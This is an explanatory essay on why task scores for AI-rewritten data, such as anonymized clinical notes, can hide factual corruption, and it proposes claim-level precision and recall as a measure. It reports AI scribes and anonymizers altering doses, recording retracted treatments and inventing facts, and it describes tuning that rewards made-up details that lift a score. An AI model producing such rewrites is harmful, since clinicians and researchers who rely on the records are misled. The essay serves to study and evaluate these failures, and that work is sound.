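# When task metrics hide semantic corruption in data transformed by AI models

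## Data rewritten by models, and how it is scored

Companies, hospitals and research groups use AI models to transform data they already hold. A model may remove names from medical notes, condense a consultation into a page, clean up web text before another model trains on it, or fill in the missing parts of a scan. There is often too much output for anyone to read, so developers check it indirectly by running a task on it. For example, if a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) puts the rewritten notes in the same categories as the originals, the developers conclude that the rewriting worked. This check measures only whether the data still serve that one task, so it can miss changes to facts in individual records that other people may rely on.

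Take an invented note that a family doctor writes after a telephone call:

> 12 March, telephone. Rosa Delgado, 71, takes warfarin 3 mg daily. Nosebleeds since Sunday. Her daughter gave her ibuprofen for her knee on Saturday. I considered stopping the warfarin but am continuing it. Blood test tomorrow.

The practice wants to share its notes with researchers, so it has a language model rewrite them without the patients' names. The model returns:

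> 12 March, telephone. Ana Torres, 71, takes warfarin 5 mg daily and has had nosebleeds since Sunday. Her doctor gave her ibuprofen for her knee on Saturday. I have stopped the warfarin. Blood test tomorrow.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. A researcher who studies side effects runs a classifier that labels each note "drug reaction" or "no reaction". It correctly labels both versions of the note "drug reaction". The practice asked for the new name, but the dose has also changed from 3 mg to 5 mg, the ibuprofen now looks like a doctor's mistake, and the patient appears to have stopped taking a drug that she still takes.

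Models have made similar errors on real material. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had language models rephrase hospital notes, and one of the three researchers then checked sample outputs by hand. The false claims included attributing a physical therapist's clearance to an occupational therapist and describing a current smoker as a former one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as given. Two scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists keeping a statement that the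 speaker later corrected as one of their predictable faults.

### Transformations and the people who use them

A *transformation* is any step in which a model produces a new version (the *transformed record*) of an original note, review, transcript or scan (the *source record*). The warfarin example involves anonymizing, where the model either deletes personal details (redaction) or replaces them with realistic fakes (substitution). Rephrasing keeps the content and changes the wording, often to make more or cleaner training text. Liu and colleagues used three fairly small models to rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes, producing 9.1 billion words.

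AI scribes transcribe and summarize. Twenty-seven of them are in use in Britain's National Health Service, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Data cleaning includes removing clutter from web pages and preparing documents for a search system. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a set of 3,462 such tasks, gave models instructions with several steps, and the models often returned plausible-looking text without following the steps in order. Other transformations include translation and image reconstruction, in which a model builds a full scan from incomplete measurements.

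Fully synthetic data are a related case, in which a model learns from a whole collection of records and generates new ones that do not correspond to any single original. One of the standard tests for rewritten data comes from research on synthetic data.

People often use transformed records that they did not make. Another doctor may read the warfarin note next month, or a researcher may pool it with thousands of others. Increasingly, another model processes the record next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies how AI-written notes affect the language models that process them.

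These later users often cannot go back to the source. Anonymization is meant to prevent them from doing so, because a researcher who could look up the original record would also learn the patient's name. Access to medical records is also tightly controlled, and Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) gave this as their reason for generating synthetic patients in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*.

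With AI scribes, the source may no longer exist. Jane, which makes software for clinics, has its scribe delete each recording by default as soon as the draft note exists. According to Microsoft's *View your recording transcript (nursing)*, the transcript behind an AI-drafted nursing record stays available during the nurse's current shift. Vendors differ considerably on this, as *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* points out. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* favors preserving patients' own words, but it also lists serious reasons against doing so: privacy rules that limit how much data a clinic may store and for how long, the risk of a breach, and the legal exposure if a verbatim transcript contradicts the signed note. But a transcript that contradicts the note is also what someone would need to find the error.

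### Task metrics

A *task metric* is a score for transformed data that reflects how well some later task works on them. The simplest is *label agreement*, and it comes in two forms. Write $x_i$ for a source record, $T(x_i)$ for its transformed version, $f$ for the classifier and $y_i$ for the known correct label. Over $N$ records, agreement with the classifier's own label on the source is

$$A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) = f(x_i)\right]$$

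and agreement with the correct label is

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. Three invented notes are enough to see the difference:

| Note | Correct label | Classifier on source | Classifier on rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and nosebleeds | drug reaction | drug reaction | drug reaction |
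| Sprained ankle | no reaction | no reaction | no reaction |
| Rash after penicillin | drug reaction | no reaction | no reaction |

Agreement with the source label is 3 out of 3, but agreement with the correct label is 2 out of 3 because the classifier misses the penicillin rash in both the original and the rewrite. The second score therefore mixes the classifier's own mistakes with any damage from the rewriting, and it means little without the classifier's accuracy on the originals, which here is also 2 out of 3.

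Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025), in *Tau-Eval*, a software framework for testing anonymizers, make that comparison the definition of lost utility. They train a classifier on original texts, score it on original test texts, score it again on anonymized versions of the same texts, and subtract:

$$\Delta = U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{anonymized}}$$

The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the task. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B removed personal details, accuracy in telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 95.2% to 94.6%. With the same anonymizer, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 51.6% on MedNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one clinical statement follows from another.

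The *train-on-transformed test* asks instead whether the new data can teach a model. Let $D$ be a set of labelled source records and $f_{T(D)}$ a classifier trained on their transformed versions, with the labels kept. Its score on $M$ real records that were not in $D$ is

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{T(D)}(x_j) = y_j\right]$$

With made-up numbers for the doctor's practice:

1. Rewrite 800 labelled notes and train a classifier on the rewrites.
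2. Run it on 200 other notes in their original form. It labels 174 correctly, so $S = 0.87$.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on the 800 originals. It labels 176 correctly, or 0.88, so the rewriting cost 0.01.

Hyland and colleagues introduced this test for synthetic data in 2017, under the name "train on synthetic, test on real". They trained a generator on part of the real data, trained a classifier on the generator's labelled output, and scored the classifier on the real examples they had held back. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier trained on real data reached an accuracy of 0.991, and one trained on synthetic data reached 0.975. They also ran the test in reverse, training on real digits and testing on synthetic ones, which gave 0.988. They trusted that version less because a generator that produces only the same few convincing digits would still do well on it.

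Variants are common. For example, Liu and colleagues compared a classifier trained and tested on rewritten notes with one trained and tested on the originals. They did not mix the two kinds of text because a classifier trained on one and tested on the other may perform worse simply because the writing style changed.

### Why task metrics are popular

Cost is a large part of why data rewritten by models is scored with task metrics instead of being checked directly. The older way to judge a generated clinical note is to compare it with an expert's note, which is expensive to obtain. Hyland and colleagues called human judging "impractical and costly", and added that signals from an intensive care unit can look completely random to anyone without medical training. Checking facts directly is expensive even when a model does it. Liu and colleagues ran their classification tasks on 546,000 notes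 but fact-checked a sample of only 25, because one long note and its rewrite sometimes took more than 500 calls to the checking model.

The better argument, I think most practitioners would say, is that a task metric has a purpose built into it.

Loiseau and colleagues observe in *Tau-Eval* that an anonymized medical report has to keep its clinical patterns, while a legal document may need its syntax intact. General text-similarity measures don't account for these differences. One such measure, BERTScore, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance on MedNLI but 0.01 with performance on a hate-speech task. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) also treats the effect on downstream tasks as a critical part of any evaluation.

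"Utility" in this literature does not always refer to a task metric. *AgentStealth* (2025) computes utility without a classifier or labels, by averaging three measures of word overlap and a language model's rating of how similar the original and rewritten texts are in meaning.

### What a typical evaluation reports

*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) compared six ways of anonymizing more than 10,000 customer-service conversations. Presidio, from Microsoft, and DLP, from Google, are widely used tools. ZSTS is an earlier research method that deletes or replaces words to which a language model assigns low probability. The last two rows show results for the method the paper proposes, in which a language model on the organization's own machines replaces personal details with realistic fakes.

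| Method | Personal details removed | Sentiment label unchanged | Questions about names and the like answered correctly | Training error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.56 | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.030 |
| DLP | 0.65 | 1.000 | 0.36 | 0.032 |
| ZSTS, deletion only | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.26 | 0.417 |
| ZSTS with substitution | 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| GPT-oss | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.96 | 0.029 |
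| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.038 |

The sentiment column measures label agreement in its first form. A rule-based program labels each text positive, neutral or negative before and after anonymization, and the column gives the share of labels that stay the same. The training column is a train-on-transformed measure. A small model learns to predict the original text's sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, from the anonymized text alone, and the column gives its average error. Here the test texts are anonymized as well. For the question column, GPT-3.5 answered questions about 50 of the conversations.

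Every method scores at least 0.993 on sentiment, including the one that deletes so much text that only 0.26 of the questions are answered correctly. The two best rows come from a prompt that has the model replace all numbers, including dates, with fake ones of the same type. In a shop's chat log, these are mostly phone numbers and order codes, and replacing them is acceptable. In the warfarin note, the same prompt would change the dose but very probably leave the label "drug reaction" unchanged.

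The 0.96 in the question column also needs a qualification. For methods that substituted fakes, Albanese and colleagues used the table of substitutions to restore the originals where needed before comparing answers. That makes sense for a company that keeps the table and only wants to hide names from an outside model. But a researcher who receives the anonymized text without the table can't restore the originals this way, so the score may not apply to their use.

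### From the score to the content

*Semantic fidelity* is how closely the content of a transformed record matches that of its source, apart from intended changes such as Rosa Delgado's new name. *Semantic corruption* is an unintended change of content, in which something is invented, left out, altered or attached to the wrong person or thing.

A rewritten record can remain useful for its task and still contain invented facts. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) rewrote short biographies and measured how often a classifier could still pick the person's correct occupation. Several methods reached 100%, though the paper describes classification metrics as "relatively permissive". Seven annotators then judged 100 examples from the biographies and from a set of chatbot prompts, without knowing which model had produced which text. In one method, one model tries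 to uncover the hidden details and another rewrites the text in response. For that method, 86% of the judgments were that the text still served its task, but only 42% were that it was free of invented facts. The study is small and the annotators came from the researchers' organization, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to a few careless raters.

Suppose a researcher receives the rewritten warfarin note with a label agreement of 0.99, but cannot see the source. The researcher has to decide how far that score justifies trusting the words "warfarin 5 mg daily". Doctors face a similar problem when a drug trial reports a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for strokes and deaths.

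## What agreement on labels can show

A label agreement of 0.99 shows that nearly all the rewritten notes stayed in the same category as their originals. The case against reading more into it has three premises:

1. A classifier gives the same label to many different records.
2. When a source record and its transformed version share a label, it follows only that both belong to the group of records with that label.
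3. The source record's group also contains false versions of the source record.

If all three hold, agreement can't rule out that a transformed record contains invented facts. In the notation used earlier, the group is

$$G(x) = \{x' : f(x') = f(x)\}$$

and agreement on a record means that $T(x)$ lies somewhere in $G(x)$. For agreement to establish semantic fidelity, every member of $G(x)$ would have to be a faithful version of $x$.

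The first two premises follow from what a classifier is. The third depends on the classifier and the record, but is easy to check for the warfarin note. Suppose there are 8 plausible daily doses, 7 weekdays on which the nosebleeds could have started, 4 people who could have given Rosa Delgado the ibuprofen, and 2 possible decisions about the warfarin (continue or stop). That makes 8 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 448 versions of the note. A classifier that responds to the combination of warfarin, ibuprofen and bleeding will label all 448 "drug reaction", although 447 are false.

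Comparing the classifier's full output instead of its final label doesn't solve the problem. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. Some of those values determine the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its 1,000 classes, and the rest don't affect them. They took the values that matter from one image and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but received exactly the same probabilities as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as common networks of the time, and an attack on one of those, ResNet-152, produced nearly the same effect. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a classifier for predicting the label but not for using everything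 in the image that bears on it.

Text scores can be similarly insensitive. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) studied the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Even after it removed all natural language from that reasoning and put the remaining lines in arbitrary order, models could still extract answers with 83% accuracy. The numbers and the stated answer mattered, and the surrounding prose was redundant.

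### Counting the bits

Information theory lets us estimate the gap. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so "drug reaction" or "no reaction" carries at most 1. If only one note in ten describes a reaction, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. Twenty yes-or-no labels carry at most 20 bits, and fewer if they overlap.

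A text carries far more information than a label. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated that English carries about 1 bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise with a language model on 925 stories and measures about 3.7 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At the paper's figure of three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. A 200-word text has a little over 1,000 characters, so it carries roughly 1,000 bits.

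That figure is approximate. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a more recent guessing experiment that put English at 1.22 bits per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the estimate keeps falling as a model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. But even if a 200-word text contained only 500 bits, twenty labels would account for at most 4% of them.

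It is fair to object that many of the 1,000 bits concern wording, which a rewrite is supposed to change. But even if we count only facts, identifying one of the 448 versions of the warfarin note takes $\log_2 448 \approx 8.8$ bits, and the label supplies none of them because it is the same for all 448.

### When every positive review becomes "Great product"

In the extreme case, a transformation replaces every positive product review with "Great product" and every negative one with "Terrible product". As long as the classifier labels those two phrases correctly, agreement between its labels on the transformed reviews and its labels on the originals is 1.00. The reviews no longer mention what the product was, what broke or how long delivery took.

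This version only loses information. Suppose the transformation instead turned every positive review into "Great product, and the battery lasts three weeks." Agreement would still be perfect, but the shop would now have thousands of reviews praising the battery life of its products, even those without batteries, such as towels.

No developer would release either version, but the deletion-only anonymizer in the customer-service comparison was a milder case. It kept nearly all the sentiment labels but few of the details.

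### Sufficient for one decision, useless for another

A shop that only wants to count its satisfied customers would lose nothing if all its reviews read "Great product" or "Terrible product". But those reviews wouldn't help it decide which part of the product to redesign. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of data is better than another for every decision.

Blackwell called any source of data about an unknown fact an *experiment*. One experiment is more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every decision they might face, whatever the stakes. As *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) sets out, Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953 showed that this holds exactly when the better experiment is *sufficient* for the other. This means that someone who has the better data could produce the worse data from it, by dropping or scrambling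 parts, without knowing the unknown fact. Economists call this step *garbling*. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) writes it as

$$E' = GE$$

where the matrices $E$ and $E'$ give the probability of each observation in each possible state of the world. Each column of $G$ lists the probabilities with which one original observation turns into each of the new ones, so its entries are never negative and they add up to 1.

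If a model's only input is the source record, its rewrite is a garbling of that record. The rewrite therefore can't be better than the source for any decision, at least for a user who can make full use of both. *On Experiments* (2025) proves this by noting that anyone who has the source could run the same transformation and then decide as a user of the rewrite would.

Two different rewrites of the same source, however, often can't be ranked. Suppose a note records whether there was a drug reaction and whether the dose was 3 mg or 5 mg, and all four combinations are equally common. These are the shares of correct answers that a reader could expect:

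| Data | Was there a drug reaction? | Was the dose 3 mg or 5 mg? |
|---|---|---|
| Source note | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite A: keeps the reaction, picks the dose by coin toss | 100% | 50% |
| Rewrite B: keeps the dose, picks the reaction by coin toss | 50% | 100% |

A reader can tell from Rewrite A whether there was a reaction, but not what the dose was. Ranking the rewrites by label agreement on "drug reaction" would put Rewrite A above Rewrite B, which is the wrong order for anyone who studies dosing.

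The *Tau-Eval* results are consistent with this. Loiseau and colleagues tested five general-purpose text measures, and none tracked the loss of performance consistently across tasks.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the user knows how the garbling works, which fails in practice. A researcher who knew that Rewrite A picks doses by coin toss would ignore them, but one who reads "warfarin 5 mg daily" without knowing this will probably enter 5 mg in a table. A missing dose would do less harm because the researcher could leave the patient out of the dose analysis.

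### What happens when developers tune on agreement

So far the classifier has only scored the transformation. Developers also use such scores to improve the transformation, and this makes the problem worse. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced, shows why. It describes the best way to compress data $X$ into a shorter version $\tilde X$ while keeping what is relevant to some other variable $Y$. The method minimizes

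$$I(\tilde X; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X; Y)$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable gives about the other. The first term penalizes keeping detail from the source, the second rewards keeping information about $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the balance. At $\beta = 0$ every record turns into the same output.

Here $X$ is the source record, $\tilde X$ the transformed record and $Y$ the label. Tishby and colleagues derived the form of the best solution:

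$$p(\tilde x \mid x) \propto p(\tilde x)\,\exp\left(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid \tilde x)\right]\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The source record $x$ enters the right-hand side only through $p(y \mid x)$, the probabilities of its labels. The transformation therefore treats two notes the same way if they are equally likely to describe a drug reaction, even if one gives a dose of 3 mg and the other 5 mg. Among all transformations that preserve a yes-or-no label perfectly, the most compressive one keeps at most 1 bit about each record. An example is replacing every positive product review with "Great product" and every negative one with "Terrible product".

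Label agreement doesn't measure what happens to content that doesn't affect the label, so the treatment of that content depends on the developers' other goals. Developers who tune on label agreement aren't usually trying to compress anything, but in anonymization they also want privacy, which is a reason to remove detail.

In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, for example, Loiseau and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise its own instructions for anonymizing biographies, scoring each version on the average of privacy and occupation-label accuracy. The researchers' hand-written instructions were to keep the person's occupation and achievements. The final instructions for one model, Mistral-Small, were to keep the occupation but remove specific achievements, along with organizations, places and dates. Occupation accuracy was 100% with both sets of instructions, and the privacy score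 rose from 58.8 to 61.2. Removing an Olympic medal is reasonable if the aim is to hide who someone is, but the score would have favored removing it even if later users had needed it.

Tuning can also directly reward invented details. In the three-note example earlier, the classifier missed the penicillin rash, so agreement with the correct labels was 2 out of 3. A rewrite that added "an allergist confirmed the reaction" would probably raise it to 3 out of 3, although no allergist saw the patient. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) describes an anonymizer that edits a text in several rounds, guided by two evaluators. One measures privacy, and the other is given the correct label and assesses how useful the draft is for the task. An invented detail that hides the person's identity and points to the right label could improve both assessments.

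### Real transformations are not built to deceive

Most developers ask for a faithful rewrite, and a good language model usually stays close to its source, so the 447 false versions of the warfarin note are possible outputs but not necessarily likely ones. The fact that classifiers give many different inputs the same label therefore can't be used to estimate how often models corrupt records, which has to be measured.

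The objection also moves the grounds for trust from the score to what people know about the model. Suppose 5% of rewritten notes contain a wrong dose. Faithful notes keep their label 99.5% of the time, and notes with a wrong dose keep it 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a note has a wrong dose, given that its label stayed the same, is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.995} \approx 0.0498$$

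Seeing the labels agree has lowered the risk from 5% to 4.98%.

Label agreement is better at detecting cruder failures. If the 5% were garbled notes that kept their label only half the time, the same calculation would put the risk at 2.6%. Agreement across a whole collection is stronger evidence, because a model that returned nonsense for every record would be very unlikely to reach 0.99 on evenly balanced labels. Label agreement is therefore a reasonable way to detect a broken pipeline.

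### Many tasks constrain more than one

Fewer records share the original's labels on twenty different tasks than share its label on any one of them. A developer who checks that a transformed record keeps its labels for diagnosis, urgency and medication has therefore ruled out more errors than one who checks only sentiment.

If a 200-word text carries 1,000 bits, there are about $2^{1000}$ plausible texts of that length. Twenty yes-or-no labels sort them into at most $2^{20}$ groups, about a million, so each group contains an average of at least $2^{980}$ texts. More labels of the same kind make little difference.

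The choice of tasks matters much more than their number. One question about the warfarin dose would catch the change from 3 mg to 5 mg, while fifty topic labels would probably miss it. A set of tasks covering every fact a later user might need would be a good safeguard, but using it would amount to checking the content itself.

### Training on transformed data is harder to fake

The strongest objection is that label agreement is the weaker of the two standard tests. In the other, the train-on-transformed test, a classifier learns from the transformed records and then labels real ones. The "Great product" trick would very likely fail this test, because a classifier trained on thousands of copies of two phrases would learn nothing about reviews that complain of a cracked hinge or praise quick delivery. To pass, the transformed records have to preserve the varied ways real text relates to the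 label.

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a survey of synthetic medical conversations and messages, calls this test "the field's most trustworthy yardstick", and for good reasons. Medical errors in generated text are often fluent enough to pass a fluency check. Synthetic text may also differ from real text in vocabulary or typical mistakes, and testing on more synthetic text won't reveal that. Existing measures of fidelity and diversity are unreliable. A score on real data partly avoids all of these problems, because the test records come from outside the generator.

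The test can also distinguish careful rewriting from careless rewriting. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) used it on student forum posts rewritten to hide their authors' style. Classifiers trained on the rewrites lost at most 1.8 points when tested on original posts. On the label that depended most on content, a rival method that preserved more of the meaning did slightly better.

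The reply to this objection comes from an experiment on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Take a photo, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the photo "cat". To a person it still looks like the same dog.
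3. Store the photo in the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on this set and test it on unaltered photos with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and with a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photo collection. In one version they picked the new class at random for each photo. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog photo to the class "cat".

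| Training data | Accuracy on real photos, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on real photos, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more surprising, because a classifier that had learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photos contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class well. The small pixel changes inserted the patterns of the new class, and the classifier learned from those. A classifier can therefore score well on real data even when its training labels contradict what a person sees in the images.

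The experiment doesn't refute the test outright. The accuracies fell by 9 to 52 points, which any developer who compared them with the baseline would have noticed. Ilyas and colleagues also made their changes deliberately, using a trained classifier. They note later work by Gabriel Goh showing that visible features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory covers only some of the images that fool classifiers, because others don't rely on such patterns at all.

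An experiment on text came much closer to passing. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 4,618 correct worked solutions to math problems, then repeated the training after replacing some of the digits with random ones.

| Training text | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
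| 20% of digits randomized | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |

With half the digits randomized, many of the worked solutions must have contained nonsensical arithmetic, yet the model kept more than three quarters of the improvement. Some of the tests are small, so differences of a point or two mean little. The model had also been trained on a good deal of mathematics beforehand, so the solutions may have served mainly as examples of how to lay out an argument, but developers usually start from pretrained models too. The test did detect some kinds of damage, since randomizing every digit ruined the model's performance and shuffling the steps of every solution erased the benefit of training.

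Some false records don't lower the score. Suppose the warfarin doses in the practice's 800 labelled notes are shuffled among the notes labelled "drug reaction", and separately among those labelled "no reaction". Many notes now give another patient's dose, but each word appears as often as before under each label. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple type that weighs each word by those counts, will therefore learn exactly the same weights and get the same score on real notes. A more complex classifier could respond to doses that no longer fit the rest of the note, but probably only if that helped it predict the label.

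A good score on the train-on-transformed test is therefore good evidence that people can use the data to train a model for the same label, and a poor score is a strong sign of damage. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend the test for that purpose, as the most decisive evidence of usefulness. Their scheme for evaluating synthetic text evaluates factual correctness at a separate level, with its own measures, such as the rates of invented and omitted content.

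## Semantic corruption and how to measure it

To count invented and omitted content, evaluators first need to exclude the changes that the user asked for. The simplest way is to make those changes to the source record first, which gives a reference record $x^*$. In the warfarin example, $x^*$ is the doctor's original note with "Ana Torres" in place of "Rosa Delgado". The transformed record $T(x)$ contains semantic corruption if it states something that $x^*$ doesn't, or leaves out something that $x^*$ states.

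The definition therefore depends on the instructions. Changing "71" to "in her seventies" is correct if a privacy rule forbids exact ages, but loses content if the practice only wanted tidier wording. An evaluator who doesn't know what the user asked for can't tell these cases apart.

A change of style is not corruption. The rewrite changed "Nosebleeds since Sunday" to "has had nosebleeds since Sunday", which states the same fact. How plausible a note looks also does not determine whether it is corrupted. The altered note looks normal because five milligrams is an ordinary daily dose of warfarin. If the doctor had mistyped the dose as an alarming 300 mg, a faithful rewrite would still give 300 mg.

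Corruption takes four main forms:

| Form | What happens | Example from the warfarin note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Content of the source is missing | The rewrite leaves out the ibuprofen |
| Fabrication | The rewrite adds something with no basis in the source | "Blood pressure 130/80", for a telephone call |
| Alteration | A detail or a decision changes | 3 mg becomes 5 mg; "continuing" becomes "stopped" |
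| Misattribution | A fact ends up with the wrong person or thing | The doctor gave her the ibuprofen, when it was her daughter |

The two alterations and the misattribution come from the rewrite quoted at the start; the other two examples are new. Without the source, some forms of corruption are easier to notice than others. A note about a drug reaction looks incomplete if it doesn't name the drug, but a note with the wrong dose still looks complete.

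### When a model adds an inference

Suppose the rewrite also said "Nosebleeds probably due to ibuprofen with warfarin." Most doctors would agree, but Rosa Delgado's doctor didn't write it. Researchers disagree about whether such an addition is a fabrication.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at Augnito, a medical AI company, argue that content in a clinical note usually isn't invented just because nobody said it outright. They studied notes that a language model had drafted from 100 conversations between doctors and patients, and had a model check the claims in each note in two rounds. In the first, it was told to flag anything that nobody had said outright. In the second, it could accept synonyms and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it had access to medical reference works. The measured rate of invented content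 averaged 35.2% in the first round and 9.1% in the second. Human annotators put it at 10.4%.

Some of the literal judge's flags are hard to defend. It rejected "emesis", the medical word for vomiting, and the drug name lisinopril, because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor never named the disease, even though the patient had burning stomach pain after meals and had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, and the doctor ordered a test for bacteria that cause ulcers. Vachhani and colleagues warn that if developers penalize such inferences, their models will produce notes that match the transcript but leave out necessary medical reasoning.

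However, the sample note in the same paper contains good evidence for the strict side. The patient said that the pain at night "sometimes wakes me up", but the note records that it wakes him "frequently". He said he had smoked for about fifteen years. The note records a "15 pack-year history", which amounts to a pack a day, although nobody asked how much he smoked. The lenient judge also accepted a plan to consider referring him to a specialist, because guidelines recommend it. The doctor hadn't mentioned a referral, but anyone who read the note later would think the doctor had. The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge and annotators can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones.

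Whether a model should add an inference depends largely on who takes responsibility for it. A doctor who reads and signs a scribe's draft adopts the diagnosis in it, so a scribe that drafts an assessment is doing what the doctor asked. But when a model anonymizes a note that a doctor signed last year, no clinician adopts what the model adds. A researcher measuring how often doctors recognize drug interactions would count Rosa Delgado's doctor as having recognized one, because of a remark that a model wrote. For that use, even a correct inference is a fabrication, so the evaluator should accept only synonyms.

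### Counting claims

The most direct measure compares the two texts fact by fact:

1. Make the intended changes in the source, which gives $x^*$.
2. Split $x^*$ and the transformed record into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one fact.
3. For each claim in the transformed record, check whether $x^*$ *entails* it, meaning that anyone who accepts $x^*$ has to accept the claim. The share that passes is the *precision*.
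4. For each claim in $x^*$, check whether the transformed record entails it. The share that passes is the *recall*.

With $C(\cdot)$ for the set of claims in a text and $\models$ for "entails",

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{c \in C(T(x)) : x^* \models c\}|}{|C(T(x))|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{c \in C(x^*) : T(x) \models c\}|}{|C(x^*)|}$$

For the warfarin note, leaving the name aside, the count looks like this:

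| Claim in the source | Claim in the rewrite | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The call took place on 12 March | Same | Yes |
| The patient is 71 | Same | Yes |
| She was taking warfarin daily | Same | Yes |
| Her dose was 3 mg | Her dose was 5 mg | No |
| Her nosebleeds began on Sunday | Same | Yes |
| She took ibuprofen for her knee on Saturday | Same | Yes |
| Her daughter gave her the ibuprofen | Her doctor gave her the ibuprofen | No |
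| The doctor considered stopping the warfarin | None | No |
| The doctor is continuing the warfarin | The doctor has stopped the warfarin | No |
| She has a blood test the next day | Same | Yes |

The source supports 6 of the rewrite's 9 claims, so precision is 0.67. The rewrite supports 6 of the source's 10 claims, so recall is 0.60. Fabrications lower precision and omissions lower recall. Alterations and misattributions lower both, because they replace a correct claim with a wrong one.

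The evaluator's choices can change these numbers even when the rewrite stays the same. If the evaluator treats "takes warfarin 3 mg daily" as one claim instead of two, precision falls to 5 out of 8 and recall to 5 out of 9. If the checker accepts that stopping a drug implies having considered stopping it, recall in the original count rises to 7 out of 10. Every claim also has the same weight, so a wrong age lowers the scores as much as a wrong decision about the warfarin.

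The checker is usually a language model, and it also makes mistakes. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one on 6,921 claims from answers that language models had written using supplied documents. Human annotators had already marked the unsupported passages. The checker flagged 86% of the claims that overlapped a marked passage, but 60% of its flags were on claims that the annotators hadn't marked. Counting its flags would give a share of unsupported claims of 37%, compared with 17% based on the annotators' marks.

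Evaluators need to measure both precision and recall, because a model can raise precision by saying less. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared several ways of repairing answers with unsupported claims. Deleting the claims produced the largest drop in the share of answers with invented content, according to three model judges, but kept only 64% of the text. Having a model rewrite the claims kept 80% of the text but produced the smallest drop.

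### RedacBench and the reverse check

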